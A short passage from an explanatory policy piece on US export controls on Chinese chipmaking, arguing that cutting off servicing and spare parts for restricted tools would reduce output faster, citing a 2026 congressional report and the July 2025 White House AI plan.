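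Restricting parts and servicing would reduce output more quickly. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted tools running. The White House's July 2025 plan for AI promised tighter controls on equipment, including key subsystems, but David Feith of the Hudson Institute later noted that the administration hadn't yet done so. If suppliers stopped servicing the tools, production would start to fall as the tools broke down, though wafers already in production would still become finished chips for up to eight months.
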